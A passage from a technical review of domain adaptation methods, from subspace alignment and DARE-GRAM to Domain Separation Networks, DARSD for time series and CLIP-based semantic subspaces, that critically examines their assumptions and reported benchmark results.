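The classes are still 1.93 apart, compared with 2 before. A threshold halfway between the target classes would misclassify only 2.7% of target points, so the information is still there, but in a different place. We can't detect the problem from the source labels, because the source error hardly changes.

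TCA with a dot-product kernel and μ near zero chooses this direction. A larger μ favours directions of large overall variance, which pulls the solution towards d. Domain invariant projection compares more than means, and no direction here makes the whole distributions equal. But with a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation 1, the squared MMD is about 0.19 along s and 0.09 along the tilted direction, so domain invariant projection also wrongly ranks the tilted direction above s.

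Subspace alignment with one direction per domain would choose s in both, because s varies more than d within each domain. But Sun and Saenko leave the means out of their method, arguing that preprocessing typically makes them zero. If that preprocessing centres each domain separately, it has the same effect as matching the means, and the error is again 31%. Their variance step rescales the source around zero, which does not move the threshold. If the preprocessing also gives each coordinate unit variance, s and d vary equally and PCA can no longer distinguish them.

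Unlabelled data contain some evidence for s. Both domains have two clusters at +1 and −1, and only the cluster sizes differ. A method that compared cluster positions instead of overall distributions could detect this, but it would still have to assume that the cluster at +1 contains the same class in both domains. If the target device reversed the sign of s and 90% of the target were negative, the unlabelled data would be identical, but the source threshold on s would be wrong 98% of the time. Identifying s as conditionally invariant therefore requires target labels or an assumption that connects target clusters to source classes.

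### Variance is a poor guide to class information

Every method except domain invariant projection uses variance to decide which directions to keep. Pan and colleagues illustrate the risk with a plot in which the direction of largest variance neither brings the domains together nor helps adaptation. The same happens in the example above if a developer pools equal numbers of source and target examples before running PCA. The variance is 2.5 along d, mostly because of the device offset, and 1.09 along s. The first principal direction is therefore about (0.35, 0.94), much closer to d than to s.

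Running PCA on each domain separately removes the offset between domains, but not variation within both. If brightness varied more than s in both sets of pictures, it would be the first principal direction of each, and the two directions would align perfectly without containing any information about the class. Discarding low-variance directions can also remove a small but reliable difference between classes.

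Fernando and colleagues limit the number of directions partly to keep the map M stable. They prove that M, estimated from samples, is close to its value for the full distributions if the gap between the variances of directions k and k + 1 is large enough. If the two variances are nearly equal, a different sample could swap the directions. For webcam to Caltech pictures, the bound allowed up to 22 directions, and cross-validation on the source labels chose 20. The bound guarantees that the map is stable, but the directions may still be uninformative.

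Their experiments show how much of the benefit comes from the choice of directions. They use two benchmarks. Office-Caltech has pictures of ten kinds of object from four sources, which gives 12 adaptation tasks. The other has pictures of five kinds of object from ImageNet, LabelMe and Caltech-256, which gives six. The experiments use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar source example, and a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary with a wide margin between classes.

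| Method | Office-Caltech, nearest neighbour | Office-Caltech, SVM | Three collections, nearest neighbour | Three collections, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 26.2% | 38.6% | 37.9% | 45.4% |
| PCA on the source, no alignment | 40.1% | 42.2% | 34.9% | 47.3% |
| PCA on the target, no alignment | 41.8% | 42.3% | 35.0% | 46.6% |
| TCA | 37.0% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 44.9% |
| Geodesic flow kernel | 39.8% | 43.4% | 34.3% | 48.6% |
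| Subspace alignment | 44.2% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 50.1% |

On Office-Caltech with a nearest-neighbour classifier, subspace alignment raised accuracy by 18.0 points over the original features. Projecting both domains onto the target's principal directions, with no alignment, raised it by 15.6 points and beat TCA and the geodesic flow kernel. On the other benchmark, the same projection lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy, and only subspace alignment improved on the original features.

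Fernando and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell the Office-Caltech domains apart. Its accuracy was 99.0% after PCA on the target and 53.2% after subspace alignment, where chance is 50%. Although alignment removed almost everything this domain classifier could use, it raised accuracy by only 2.4 points with nearest neighbour and 3.6 points with the SVM.

Source labels helped more. Fernando and colleagues used them to learn a distance that places images of the same class close together, transformed the source features with it and then ran PCA. This raised average nearest-neighbour accuracy with subspace alignment from 44.2% to 48.9%. Using partial least squares instead, another supervised technique, lowered it to 38.7%. They suspect this was because the number of directions they chose with it suited only the source. Lu and colleagues consider shared subspaces in general reasonable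 when the domains are fairly close but typically insufficient when they are not.

### When the answer is a number

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as an age or the angle of a head, and rescaling its features rescales its predictions, as in the earlier covariance matching example. In *Representation Subspace Distance for Domain Adaptation Regression*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that aligning distributions changes the scale of the features, and that this is why alignment had helped deep regression models less than classifiers.

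RSD compares only the subspaces that a batch of source features and a batch of target features span. It describes each subspace by perpendicular vectors of length 1, so the scale of the features doesn't affect the comparison, and it reduces the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. A second penalty keeps the two sets of vectors in matching order.

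RSD avoids causing a scale error, but its loss cannot detect one that already exists. If the target device doubles every feature, the target features still span the same subspace, so the angles don't change, but the predictions double (apart from any constant term). The batch size is also limited. *DARE-GRAM* (Nejjar, Wang and Fink, 2023) points out that a batch with at least as many examples as features can span the whole space in both domains, in which case all the angles are zero and there is nothing left to align.

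Nejjar and colleagues start from the final linear layer. If the rows of Z are the feature vectors of a batch and Y holds the correct answers, the least-squares weights are

β = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀY

One set of weights serves both domains, so the best weights for the source and for the target should be similar. The least-squares formula for these weights contains the inverse of the Gram matrix ZᵀZ, whose entries are sums of products of pairs of features. Two Gram matrices can be close while their inverses are far apart. For example, if the source matrix has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and the target matrix has 100 and 0.25 along the same directions, the sums of their eigenvalues differ by less than 1%. But in the second direction, the inverse has an eigenvalue of 1 for the source and 4 for the target. With the same ZᵀY, the best weight in that direction would be four times as large for the target.

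DARE-GRAM therefore aligns the inverses. It first drops the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which would make the inverse unstable, and keeps enough of the others to reach a set share of the eigenvalue sum. One loss reduces the angles between matching columns of the two inverses. Another reduces the difference between the largest eigenvalues of the two Gram matrices, which corrects the scale. The remaining factor in the formula, ZᵀY, cannot be aligned without target labels, so aligned inverses do not guarantee that both domains need the same weights.

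The scale loss can also treat a change in the answers as a change in the device. Suppose a feature equals walking speed, and speeds are spread evenly from 1 to 2 metres per second in the source and from 0.5 to 1.5 in a slower target group. The average squared speed is 2.33 in the source and 1.08 in the target. If the network could rescale the target alone, matching these values would multiply every target speed by 1.47, even though the feature was already correct. This is another case of label shift, with a range of speeds in place of a mix of classes.

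Nejjar and colleagues compared the methods on three benchmarks, using the same pretrained 18-layer network. In dSprites, the network predicts the size and position of a simple shape against different backgrounds. In MPI3D, it predicts two rotation angles of a robot arm in real and simulated pictures. In Biwi Kinect, it predicts the angles of a person's head, and the two domains are men and women. The table gives the average absolute error summed over the quantities in each benchmark, with every quantity scaled to run from 0 to 1.

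| Method | dSprites | MPI3D | Biwi Kinect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.498 | 0.377 | 0.335 |
| TCA | 0.498 | 0.373 | 0.350 |
| MMD on several layers | 0.377 | 0.278 | 0.325 |
| DANN | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.335 |
| RSD | 0.237 | 0.205 | 0.280 |
| DARE-GRAM | 0.164 | 0.160 | 0.260 |

Marginal alignment with MMD or an adversary helped on dSprites and MPI3D, but hardly at all on head angles. The regression methods did better on all three. To test the role of the inverse, Nejjar and colleagues ran parts of DARE-GRAM separately on two hard dSprites tasks. On one task, aligning the angles of the Gram matrices reduced the error only from 0.90 to 0.88, while aligning the angles of their inverses reduced it to 0.27. The scale loss alone reduced it to 0.23. On the other task, aligning the inverse angles produced most of the improvement. Combining this with the scale loss gave the lowest error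 on both tasks.

In *XPASS-Vis*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test on a much noisier task. They had 129 people rate artworks, fashion photographs and landscapes on a seven-point scale, and adapted models of individual taste from one kind of picture to another. They tuned every method without target data, as a developer would have to. They measured rank correlation, which depends only on how closely the model's ordering of the pictures matches the person's, and concordance correlation, which also falls if the predictions have the wrong scale or offset.

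| Method | Rank correlation | Concordance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.145 | 0.078 |
| DANN | 0.194 | 0.141 |
| Deep CORAL | 0.254 | 0.162 |
| RSD | 0.277 | 0.160 |
| DARE-GRAM | 0.280 | 0.152 |
| Training on target labels | 0.470 | 0.423 |

The regression methods ordered the pictures slightly better than Deep CORAL, but they did no better on the scale-dependent measure, where they should have an advantage. They also started from a base model that Deep CORAL had already adapted, so part of their lead over the other methods comes from Deep CORAL.

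In *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024) study a stricter setting, in which the developer has a trained model and unlabelled target data but no longer has the source data. They found that regression networks use very little of their feature space. In a network trained to read house numbers as quantities, only 353 of the 2,048 features ever varied, and the feature vectors lay in a 14-dimensional subspace. Matching the mean and variance of every feature fails in such networks because the loss divides by variances that are zero or nearly zero.

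Significant-subspace alignment runs PCA on the source features before deployment and stores the mean, the top 100 directions and the variance along each. At test time, it projects the target features onto these directions and adjusts the network's normalisation layers until the means and variances match the stored ones. It weights each direction v in proportion to 1 + |w·v|, where w is the weight vector of the final layer, so that directions that affect the prediction more have more influence on the alignment.

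The weighting added little because directions with high variance already tended to have larger weights. The correlation between a direction's variance and its weight was between 0.78 and 0.92 on three datasets. Variance is a better guide to which directions matter here than it was for the images used by Fernando and colleagues, probably because these features were learned from labeled data. The correlation describes only the source model's output, so it does not show that the same directions predict the label in the target domain.

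Adachi and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions account for. "Diverged" means that training failed.

| Task | No adaptation | All features aligned | Subspace aligned | Fine-tuned with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 0.406 | Diverged | 0.511 | 0.874 |
| Head angles, between men and women | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.778 | 0.915 |
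| House prices, inland to coastal California | 0.605 | Diverged | 0.639 | 0.729 |

Aligning the subspace closed between 22% and 34% of the gap to the fine-tuned model. In another task, predicting age from photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions, aligning the subspace reached 0.731, compared with 0.705 for aligning all the features.

Keeping only the directions that affect the prediction does not protect against label shift, and may expose the prediction to it more directly. The prediction is w·f plus a constant, so its average depends only on the average feature vector. If the method matches that average exactly, the average prediction is the same on the source and the target. A model trained on people whose average age is 35 would then predict an average of about 35 for a group whose average is 70. The age experiment could not test this because its target consisted of corrupted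 pictures from the same collection. Of the three tasks in the table, house-price prediction is the most likely to have different labels in the source and target, since coastal homes tend to cost more, and it showed the smallest gain.

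## Learned splits inside a network

The linear methods mostly look for shared directions in fixed features. A network can instead learn the features together with their split into shared and domain-specific parts. This makes the split more flexible, but it also gives the network more ways to lower its losses without separating anything, so the details of each loss matter.

### Two codes for every image

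Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016) argue in *Domain Separation Networks* that alignment leaves the shared features open to contamination by noise correlated with the shared content. They therefore give each domain a separate subspace for features specific to it, such as backgrounds and lighting.

A domain separation network (DSN) computes two codes for each image. A shared encoder, with the same weights for both domains, produces the shared code c. A private encoder, one for the source and another for the target, produces the private code p, which has the same length. The label classifier receives only c. A decoder receives the sum c + p and tries to redraw the image from it. Training minimises

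L_task + α L_recon + β L_difference + γ L_similarity

where L_task is the classification loss on the source labels. L_similarity aligns the shared codes of the two domains with an adversary or MMD, just as earlier methods align whole feature vectors. L_difference discourages overlap between the two codes, and L_recon measures how badly the decoder redraws the image. For an image of k pixels with an error eᵢ at pixel i, it is

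(1/k) Σ eᵢ² − ((1/k) Σ eᵢ)²

The DSN's reconstruction loss is the variance of the errors, so it does not penalize an image that is uniformly slightly too bright. Bousmalis and colleagues describe this as tolerance for a change of scale, but *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), which adapts the DSN to skin images paired with annotations, points out that the formula removes only the average error.

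Without a reconstruction loss, the private encoders could output zero for every image, which would also make L_difference zero. Bousmalis and colleagues added the loss to prevent this and to help the model generalise. But the loss depends on the codes only through their sum, c + p, so it doesn't change when a component moves from the shared code c to the private code p.

In the earlier example of a coordinate b that predicts the class only in the target, the similarity loss pushes b out of the shared code because b reveals the domain. If b affects the pixels, the reconstruction loss encourages the target's private encoder to store it. The classifier can't use b there, because it receives only the shared code.

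Reconstruction can also fail. In the skin-image experiments, the adapted DSN learned to predict the diagnosis, but its reconstruction errors on 645 validation images were no better than the reference values.

The split also does not remove the errors that unequal class shares force, because the classifier still depends on a marginally aligned code. Bousmalis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the domains differ mainly in noise, resolution, lighting and colour, and have similar distributions of object types and poses. They left Office-31 out of their tests because its domains also differ in content. For instance, some pictures labelled "backpack" show a laptop.

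### What the difference loss measures

Bousmalis and colleagues call L_difference a "soft subspace orthogonality constraint". For each domain, it is

‖CᵀP‖²

where each row of C is the shared code of one example, each row of P is its private code, and the norm adds up the squared entries. Each entry of CᵀP is the sum, over the batch, of one shared feature times one private feature. If the features average zero, the loss is zero when no shared feature correlates with any private one.

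This differs from the perpendicular directions in the phone and watch example. Suppose the shared code is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the private code is +1 or −1 depending on the background, independently of the class. If both codes use the same coordinate, the difference loss is still about zero. But their sum is 0 both for a positive example on one background and for a negative example on the other, so the decoder can't tell these cases apart. The reconstruction loss, rather than the difference loss, gives the network a reason to put the codes in different directions. In NIPS's published reviews of *Domain Separation Networks* (2016), one reviewer suggested multiplying the matrices in the opposite order, which would compare the codes example by example.

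Two codes can also be uncorrelated and still share information. If a shared feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 and a private feature is its square, their products are −8, −1, 1 and 8, which sum to zero, even though the shared feature determines the private one. *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) makes a related criticism, that the constraint may be too weak to remove redundancy among the private codes, and replaces the separate private encoders with a single one.

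The constraint is too strong in other networks. Many use rectified units, whose output is never negative. Every entry of CᵀP is then a sum of non-negative terms, which is zero only if the shared feature and the private feature are never active on the same image. This holds for every pair of features, so satisfying the constraint exactly would make one of the two codes all zeros for each image. Another NIPS reviewer doubted for a similar reason that the constraint would work in deep networks. The skin-image study avoids this problem by first subtracting each feature's average.

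### Where the DSN's gains come from

Bousmalis and colleagues tested the DSN on digits and traffic signs. MNIST-M consists of MNIST's handwritten digits blended into photographic backgrounds. The table gives target accuracy for the adversarial version, which did better than the MMD version.

| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | Synthetic digits to house numbers | House numbers to MNIST | Synthetic to real traffic signs |
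|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.6% | 86.7% | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| DANN | 77.4% | 90.3% | 70.7% | 92.9% |
| DSN without the difference loss | 80.3% | 89.2% | 80.5% | 91.9% |
| DSN with ordinary squared error | 80.4% | 89.0% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| Full DSN | 83.2% | 91.2% | 82.7% | 93.1% |
| Training on target labels | 98.7% | 92.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The full DSN beat the DANN on all four tasks, by 12 points on the task with house numbers as the source and by less than one point on two others. The difference loss accounts for one to three points. Without it, the DSN still beat the DANN by ten points on the house-number task but did slightly worse on both tasks with synthetic sources. Most of the house-number gain must therefore come from the private encoders, the reconstruction or both. Bousmalis and colleagues changed the form of the reconstruction loss but never removed it, so we can't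 tell from their results how much each contributes.

"Domain Separation Networks" also reports an experiment on recognising objects and estimating their three-dimensional pose, with computer renderings as the source and photographs as the target. The DANN and the DSN both recognised nearly every object. The average pose error was 89.2 degrees without adaptation, 56.6 with the DANN, 53.3 with the DSN and 6.5 for a network trained on target labels. The split recovered very little of the pose information that the DANN had failed to transfer.

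The best evidence that the shared and private codes hold what their names suggest comes from decoding them separately. On MNIST-M, the shared code alone gives a clean digit like those in the source, and the private code gives the background. This is a favourable case, because MNIST-M combines digits with unrelated backgrounds, so the two parts are separate. Bousmalis and colleagues say that the pictures are less clear on the other tasks. One NIPS reviewer wondered how the private codes contribute, since the classifier doesn't use them.

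Bousmalis and colleagues chose the hyperparameters of every method using labels for about a thousand target images per task. They had tried a criterion that needs no target labels, but it did not always agree with test accuracy. A reviewer objected that so many labels are enough to train a strong digit classifier directly. The comparison between methods is fair because all of them were tuned this way, but all the scores are higher than a developer without target labels should expect.

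### DARSD, step by step

Cai and colleagues, whose criticism of whole-feature alignment opened the case for splitting, replace the pair of encoders with a single extractor and one learned matrix. Their method, DARSD, is for time series such as sensor recordings. A four-layer convolutional network turns each recording into a feature vector f of 128 numbers. The matrix B has 128 rows and 24 columns, and its columns are perpendicular directions meant to span the domain-invariant subspace. Three operations follow:

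w = Bᵀf, then ŵ = softmax(w), then f̂ = Bŵ

The first step computes the 24 coordinates of f along the columns of B. The softmax replaces each coordinate wᵢ with e^(wᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(wⱼ) over all 24 coordinates, so the results are positive and add up to 1. The last step turns these 24 values back into a vector of 128 numbers, the reconstructed feature.

A discriminator learns to tell original features f from reconstructed ones f̂, while the rest of the network learns to make them hard to distinguish. Cai and colleagues want the reconstruction to keep as much of the invariant part as possible. They assume this part dominates f, so a faithful reconstruction will contain it.

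The method then labels the target examples. For each class, it keeps a prototype, which is a running average of the class's reconstructed source features. It assigns each target example to the class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to it, and uses that similarity as a confidence score.

A value η that grows during training divides the target examples into confident and distrusted ones. The paper's main formula uses η as a threshold that the confidence must reach, so raising it would leave fewer confident examples. The appendix instead defines η as the fraction of examples that count as confident, so raising it would add more. Only the fraction fits the description of "progressive inclusion". A threshold also makes little sense at the starting value of 0.1, because even very different features would pass it. After the softmax, a feature concentrated on one column and one spread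 evenly over all 24 have a cosine similarity of 1/√24, or about 0.2.

Three contrastive losses then shape the reconstructed features:

- Supervised aggregation pulls together all source features and confident target features with the same label, from either domain, and pushes different labels apart.
- Self-supervised consistency pulls each distrusted target feature towards the feature of an altered copy of the same recording, and away from other distrusted features.
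- Anti-divergence regularisation pulls each distrusted target feature towards the most similar source feature.

The total loss adds the first two losses at full weight and the anti-divergence and discriminator losses at half weight. A final classifier learns from the source features and their labels.

### Does the algebra find the shared part?

Cai and colleagues write f as f_inv + f_spe, the sum of an invariant and a domain-specific part, and justify the projection with

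Bᵀf = Bᵀ(f_inv + f_spe) = Bᵀf_inv

The last step drops Bᵀf_spe, which is zero only if the domain-specific part is already perpendicular to every column of B. The proof in the paper's appendix gets this from the assumption B*ᵀB = I, where B* is the true invariant basis. Each column of B must then have a dot product of 1 with the matching column of B*. Since the columns have length 1, this is possible only if they are identical, so the proof assumes that B already equals B*. It shows that a network with the right basis can compute the right coordinates, but not that training finds that basis.

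The assumption would not be enough if the columns of B could have other lengths. In the phone and watch example, B* is the horizontal direction (1, 0). The vector (1, 1) also has a dot product of 1 with B*, but its dot product with the watch's data includes the watch's full vertical offset.

Any set of perpendicular directions divides f into a part inside their span and a part outside it. The vertical axis also splits the phone and watch data exactly, but it puts the difference between the devices in the "invariant" part.

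### What the softmax changes

The softmax makes f̂ a weighted average of the columns of B, and the map from f to f̂ is no longer linear. Without the softmax, f̂ would be BBᵀf, the orthogonal projection of f. Suppose B has both axes of the phone and watch example as its columns, because training hasn't yet found the right subspace.

| | Coordinates | After the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting, phone | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0.27) |
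| Walking, phone | (4, 0) | (0.98, 0.02) |
| Sitting, watch | (1, 3) | (0.12, 0.88) |
| Walking, watch | (4, 3) | (0.73, 0.27) |

The softmax maps walking on the watch and sitting on the phone to the same point, because adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change a softmax, and (4, 3) is (1, 0) with 3 added to both. The softmax therefore always removes one direction inside the chosen subspace, whether or not that direction is useful. Keeping only the horizontal axis, which is the right answer for a linear projection, would be worse, because the softmax of a single number is always 1 and every example would end up at the same point.

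The softmax also makes the result depend on the scale of the features. If a device doubles every reading and the feature (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), the weights move from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.88, 0.12). A linear projection would keep the same direction, so the doubling would not change cosine similarities.

Cai and colleagues added the softmax to suppress domain-specific noise. They reason that invariant patterns dominate B, so exaggerating the differences between coordinates emphasises those patterns. But the softmax gives more weight to large coordinates whatever their source, and in the watch's data for sitting, the largest coordinate is the watch's offset.

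The method can still work, because with 24 columns and a trainable extractor the network has enough flexibility to learn features that remain useful after the softmax. Its success would then come from the features, the basis and the softmax adapting to one another, and the theorem about projections would not describe the result.

### Where the invariance comes from

Unlike the discriminator in a DANN, the one in DARSD compares original features with reconstructed ones. Both sets contain source and target examples, and the loss uses no domain labels. If the source and target features formed two distant clusters, a reconstruction that reproduced both faithfully would reduce this discriminator to chance accuracy but leave the domains as far apart as before.

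Cai and colleagues give two conflicting explanations of the reconstruction loss. They write in their ablation study that without it the basis may capture domain-specific information, but in their hyperparameter analysis that weighting it too heavily forces the model to include such information to keep the reconstruction consistent. The second explanation fits the loss better, since the loss favors keeping whatever f contains.

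Any invariance must therefore come mainly from the clustering losses, which make DARSD a form of class-wise alignment with pseudo-labels. Like other class-wise methods, it doesn't require each class to be equally common in both domains, so label shift alone doesn't force errors.

But the method also depends on its first pseudo-labels. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, the target's positive examples lie on top of the source's negative ones, so the prototypes would label every target example wrongly. Supervised aggregation would then tighten the mislabelled clusters. The anti-divergence loss has a similar risk, because it pulls each distrusted example towards its nearest source example, regardless of that example's class.

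### DARSD's results

The tests cover 53 transfer tasks in four datasets. In WISDM, HAR and HHAR, people wear or carry motion sensors during activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. Each person is a domain, and each recording belongs to one of six classes. In MFD, the recordings are vibration signals from machine bearings, the three classes are fault conditions, and the four domains are working conditions of the machine.

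Cai and colleagues compared DARSD with 12 other methods, including Tzeng and colleagues' mean penalty, Deep CORAL and CDAN, and averaged ten runs for each task. They report macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. An average rank of 1 would mean that DARSD ranked first on every task. The two columns on the right show averages of the scores in their tables.

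| Data | Tasks | Average rank of DARSD | Next best average rank | Mean macro-F1 of DARSD | Best mean among the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISDM | 19 | 1.42 | 3.32 | 0.685 | 0.585 |
| HAR | 11 | 1.64 | 3.64 | 0.833 | 0.793 |
| HHAR | 13 | 1.31 | 3.38 | 0.629 | 0.577 |
| MFD | 10 | 2.10 | 3.10 | 0.796 | 0.753 |

Cai and colleagues state that DARSD was best on 35 of the 53 tasks. Their tables show 34, including one tie, because DARSD wins 14 of the WISDM tasks, not 15. That is still far more than any other method. Ranks exaggerate the lead somewhat, since the gap in mean score is between four and ten points, and the paper does not report how much the scores varied between runs.

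The results on the machine-fault dataset (MFD) do not fit well with Cai and colleagues' claim that adversarial methods risk discarding valid information. Two adversarial methods, CDAN and CoDATS, shared second place. DARSD lost five tasks, all to methods that they classify as adversarial. From condition 1 to condition 2, for instance, CoDATS scored 0.919 and DARSD 0.776. DARSD was better on average, but whole-feature adversarial alignment was often better for a particular pair of conditions.

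Some of the baseline scores also appear to come from earlier papers. Cai and colleagues write that all methods used the same network architecture. But on five HHAR tasks, their scores for the contrastive method CLUDA match the scores in the paper that introduced it, Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Zhang's *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series* (2022), to three decimals. On four HAR tasks, their CLUDA scores are lower than the published ones. On one of these, from person 20 to person 6, they report 0.959 instead of 1.000. DARSD wins that task with 0.967, but would not have won against the published CLUDA score.

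Cai and colleagues say that their settings are stable, with the best results at 24 basis vectors for 128 features. They tested this on two of the 53 tasks, which suggests that target scores influenced the choice. The paper appears to have no public reviews, and its latest version, from August 2025, has no link to code, so only an independent benchmark could show how much of the lead would remain under equal conditions.

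### The ablation

An ablation study removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. Cai and colleagues ran one on five tasks, and the table gives the macro-F1 scores. "WISDM 12→19" means that person 12 is the source and person 19 the target.

| Version | WISDM 12→19 | HAR 20→6 | HHAR 8→6 | WISDM 12→28 | HHAR 7→4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No basis and no discriminator | 0.435 | 0.667 | 0.052 | 0.450 | 0.055 |
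| Basis, but no discriminator | 0.795 | 0.866 | 0.808 | 0.800 | 0.749 |
| No consistency or anti-divergence loss | 0.606 | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| No anti-divergence loss | 0.831 | 0.903 | 0.862 | 0.783 | 0.782 |
| Full DARSD | 0.883 | 0.967 | 0.844 | 0.822 | 0.813 |

Cai and colleagues conclude from the first and last rows that explicit decomposition is fundamentally important, but the two HHAR scores in the first row are too low to support this. On HHAR 8→6, the version without the basis had an accuracy of 18.3%, close to the one in six expected from random guessing. If a network gives every example the same label, and that label is right 18.3% of the time, its F1 score is 2 × 0.183 / 1.183 = 0.309 for that class and 0 for the other five. The average over the six classes is 0.052, the figure in the table. The same calculation for HHAR 7→4, where accuracy was 19.9%, gives 0.055,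 which also matches.

The network without the basis had therefore almost certainly collapsed to giving the same answer for every input on both tasks. Results from a collapsed network can't show how well whole-feature alignment works. On the same tasks, the weakest of the 12 competing methods scored 0.334 and 0.344, and Deep CORAL scored 0.728 and 0.608.

On HAR 20→6 and WISDM 12→19, the network without the basis scored within the range of the competing methods, so the gains of 0.30 and 0.45 there are more credible. But the network in the first row lacks all three of the learned subspace, the softmax and the discriminator. The softmax confines f̂ to a small region, where its length is between about 0.2 and 1, and this alone might stabilise the contrastive training. Training one network with a fixed random basis and another with a learned basis but no softmax would show whether learning a shared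 subspace adds anything beyond this.

The other rows support the view that the clustering losses account for much of the improvement. Adding the discriminator to a network that already has everything else raises the score by 0.02 to 0.10. Adding the two losses for distrusted target examples raises it by 0.06 to 0.28. The anti-divergence loss contributes the smaller part of that increase and slightly lowers the score on HHAR 8→6.

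### Other ways to split a time series

Other time-series methods divide shared from domain-specific content differently, and some were tested against a baseline that works. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Domain and General Representations for Time Series Classification*, use two networks that exchange information between their layers. The deep network produces the invariant features, which an adversary aligns. The shallow network produces the domain-specific features and is trained through a classifier that predicts the domain from them.

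Chen, Yan and colleagues point out a weakness in this kind of training. Once the shallow network has learned one difference that identifies the domain, the training doesn't push it to learn others. They therefore train it on shuffled, cropped, noisy and partly reversed copies of the recordings, so that it has to learn several. They also add a loss that confines the source examples of each class to a small sphere. Their method gave the following accuracies, where CHARGE is a dataset on electric vehicles.

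| Data | Full method | Without the domain-specific network | Without the class spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARGE | 56.5% | 57.0% | 49.6% |
| HAR | 85.2% | 85.0% | 76.8% |
| WISDM | 78.6% | 77.0% | 77.0% |

Removing the domain-specific network hardly changed the result on two datasets and lowered it by 1.6 points on the third. Removing the class spheres lowered it by seven or eight points on two of the three. In this method too, most of the benefit comes from keeping the classes compact, and little of it from the split.

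The split matters more in *CauDiTS* (Lu and Sun, 2024), which divides the links between variables, such as the channels of a sensor, instead of the feature vector. An attention module estimates how strongly each variable influences the others, and a learned mask sorts these links into shared and domain-specific ones. One graph network computes the invariant features from the shared links, and another computes the domain-specific features from the rest.

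A version with only the basic losses reached average accuracies of 78%, 68%, 72% and 56% on four datasets, including HAR, HHAR and WISDM. Adding the mask raised these to 85%, 74%, 85% and 63%, and adding the remaining losses, which again cluster the classes, raised them to 94%, 84%, 97% and 80%. This is better evidence for a split than DARSD's first row because the network already worked before the mask was added. But Lu and Sun added the parts in a fixed order, and the mask might improve accuracy less in a network that already had the clustering losses.

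Cai and colleagues cite Lu and Sun but don't compare DARSD with their method. The two papers' main results share eleven tasks. Lu and Sun's method scored higher on seven of them, with a mean macro-F1 of 0.748 against 0.704 for DARSD. Lu and Sun also chose their hyperparameters on source data alone. The two groups may have divided the recordings differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they cast doubt on DARSD's claim to the best results.

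Unlike DARSD, some recent methods check or train the residual directly. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) computes the domain-specific part of a health record's features as the residual of a projection and trains a classifier to predict the domain from it. This training puts domain information into the residual, but the argument that it also removes that information from the other part assumes that alignment has already made the discrepancy between the domains small. A residual that predicts the domain well can also contain information about the patient's outcome.

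*SIFT* (2026) divides the features of large pretrained time-series models by singular value into a dominant core, a subordinate part and noise, and compares each across datasets. The core is very similar between related datasets and much less so between unrelated ones, while the similarity of the noise differs little between the two cases. These results show that the strongest directions carry structure that related datasets share, but not that they carry the information a particular label depends on.

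The split is more natural in forecasting. *Invariant Representation Learning for Source-Free Time Series Forecasting with LLM-Centric Proxy Denoising* (2025) proposes one feature that follows the seasonal pattern and doesn't respond to small changes in the trend, and another that does the opposite. One can test this by changing the trend of a recording and measuring whether the seasonal feature changes. No such direct test exists for "semantic" and "domain-specific" content in general.

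*Time Series Domain Adaptation via Channel-Selective Representation Alignment* aligns each sensor channel separately and also aligns a weighted combination of selected channels, because a shift is often much more severe in some channels than in others. If one axis of an accelerometer is unreliable after a change of device, the method can give that axis less weight without finding a subspace. *Efficient Source-Free Time-Series Adaptation via Parameter Subspace Disentanglement* (Patel, Sandino and colleagues, 2025) uses similar vocabulary, but it factorises the model's weights to make adaptation more efficient and does not divide the model's features into shared and domain-specific content.

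## Subspaces built from class names

DARSD and the domain separation network learn from training data which part of a feature identifies the class. Vision-language models let researchers choose that part in advance, using words. The best known, CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

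CLIP can classify images without labelled examples. Its text encoder embeds a phrase containing each class name, such as "a photo of a bicycle", and the image is assigned the class whose phrase embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes this as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. The inputs and weights have length 1, and a temperature scales the similarities before they are converted to probabilities.

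Several methods published in 2026 treat the span of the class-name vectors as the semantic subspace. The phrase for "bicycle" is the same for photographs and sketches, so this subspace doesn't depend on either domain.

### SPACE

Manesco, Jodas and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, put the vectors t₁, …, t_K of the K class names into the columns of a matrix T and compute its singular value decomposition, T = UΣVᵀ. The leading columns of U form a basis B. An image vector z then has a semantic part p and a residual r:

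p = Bᵀz and r = z − Bp

This is the orthogonal projection from the phone and watch example, with a basis that comes from words instead of sensor data.

Training starts from CLIP and updates only the last block and the final projection layer of the image encoder. A classification loss on the labelled source images uses the cosine similarities between p and the projected class names Bᵀt_k. The same loss applies to pseudo-labelled target images whose highest similarity exceeds 0.9. A further loss, with a weight of 0.1, reduces the maximum mean discrepancy between the source and target residuals.

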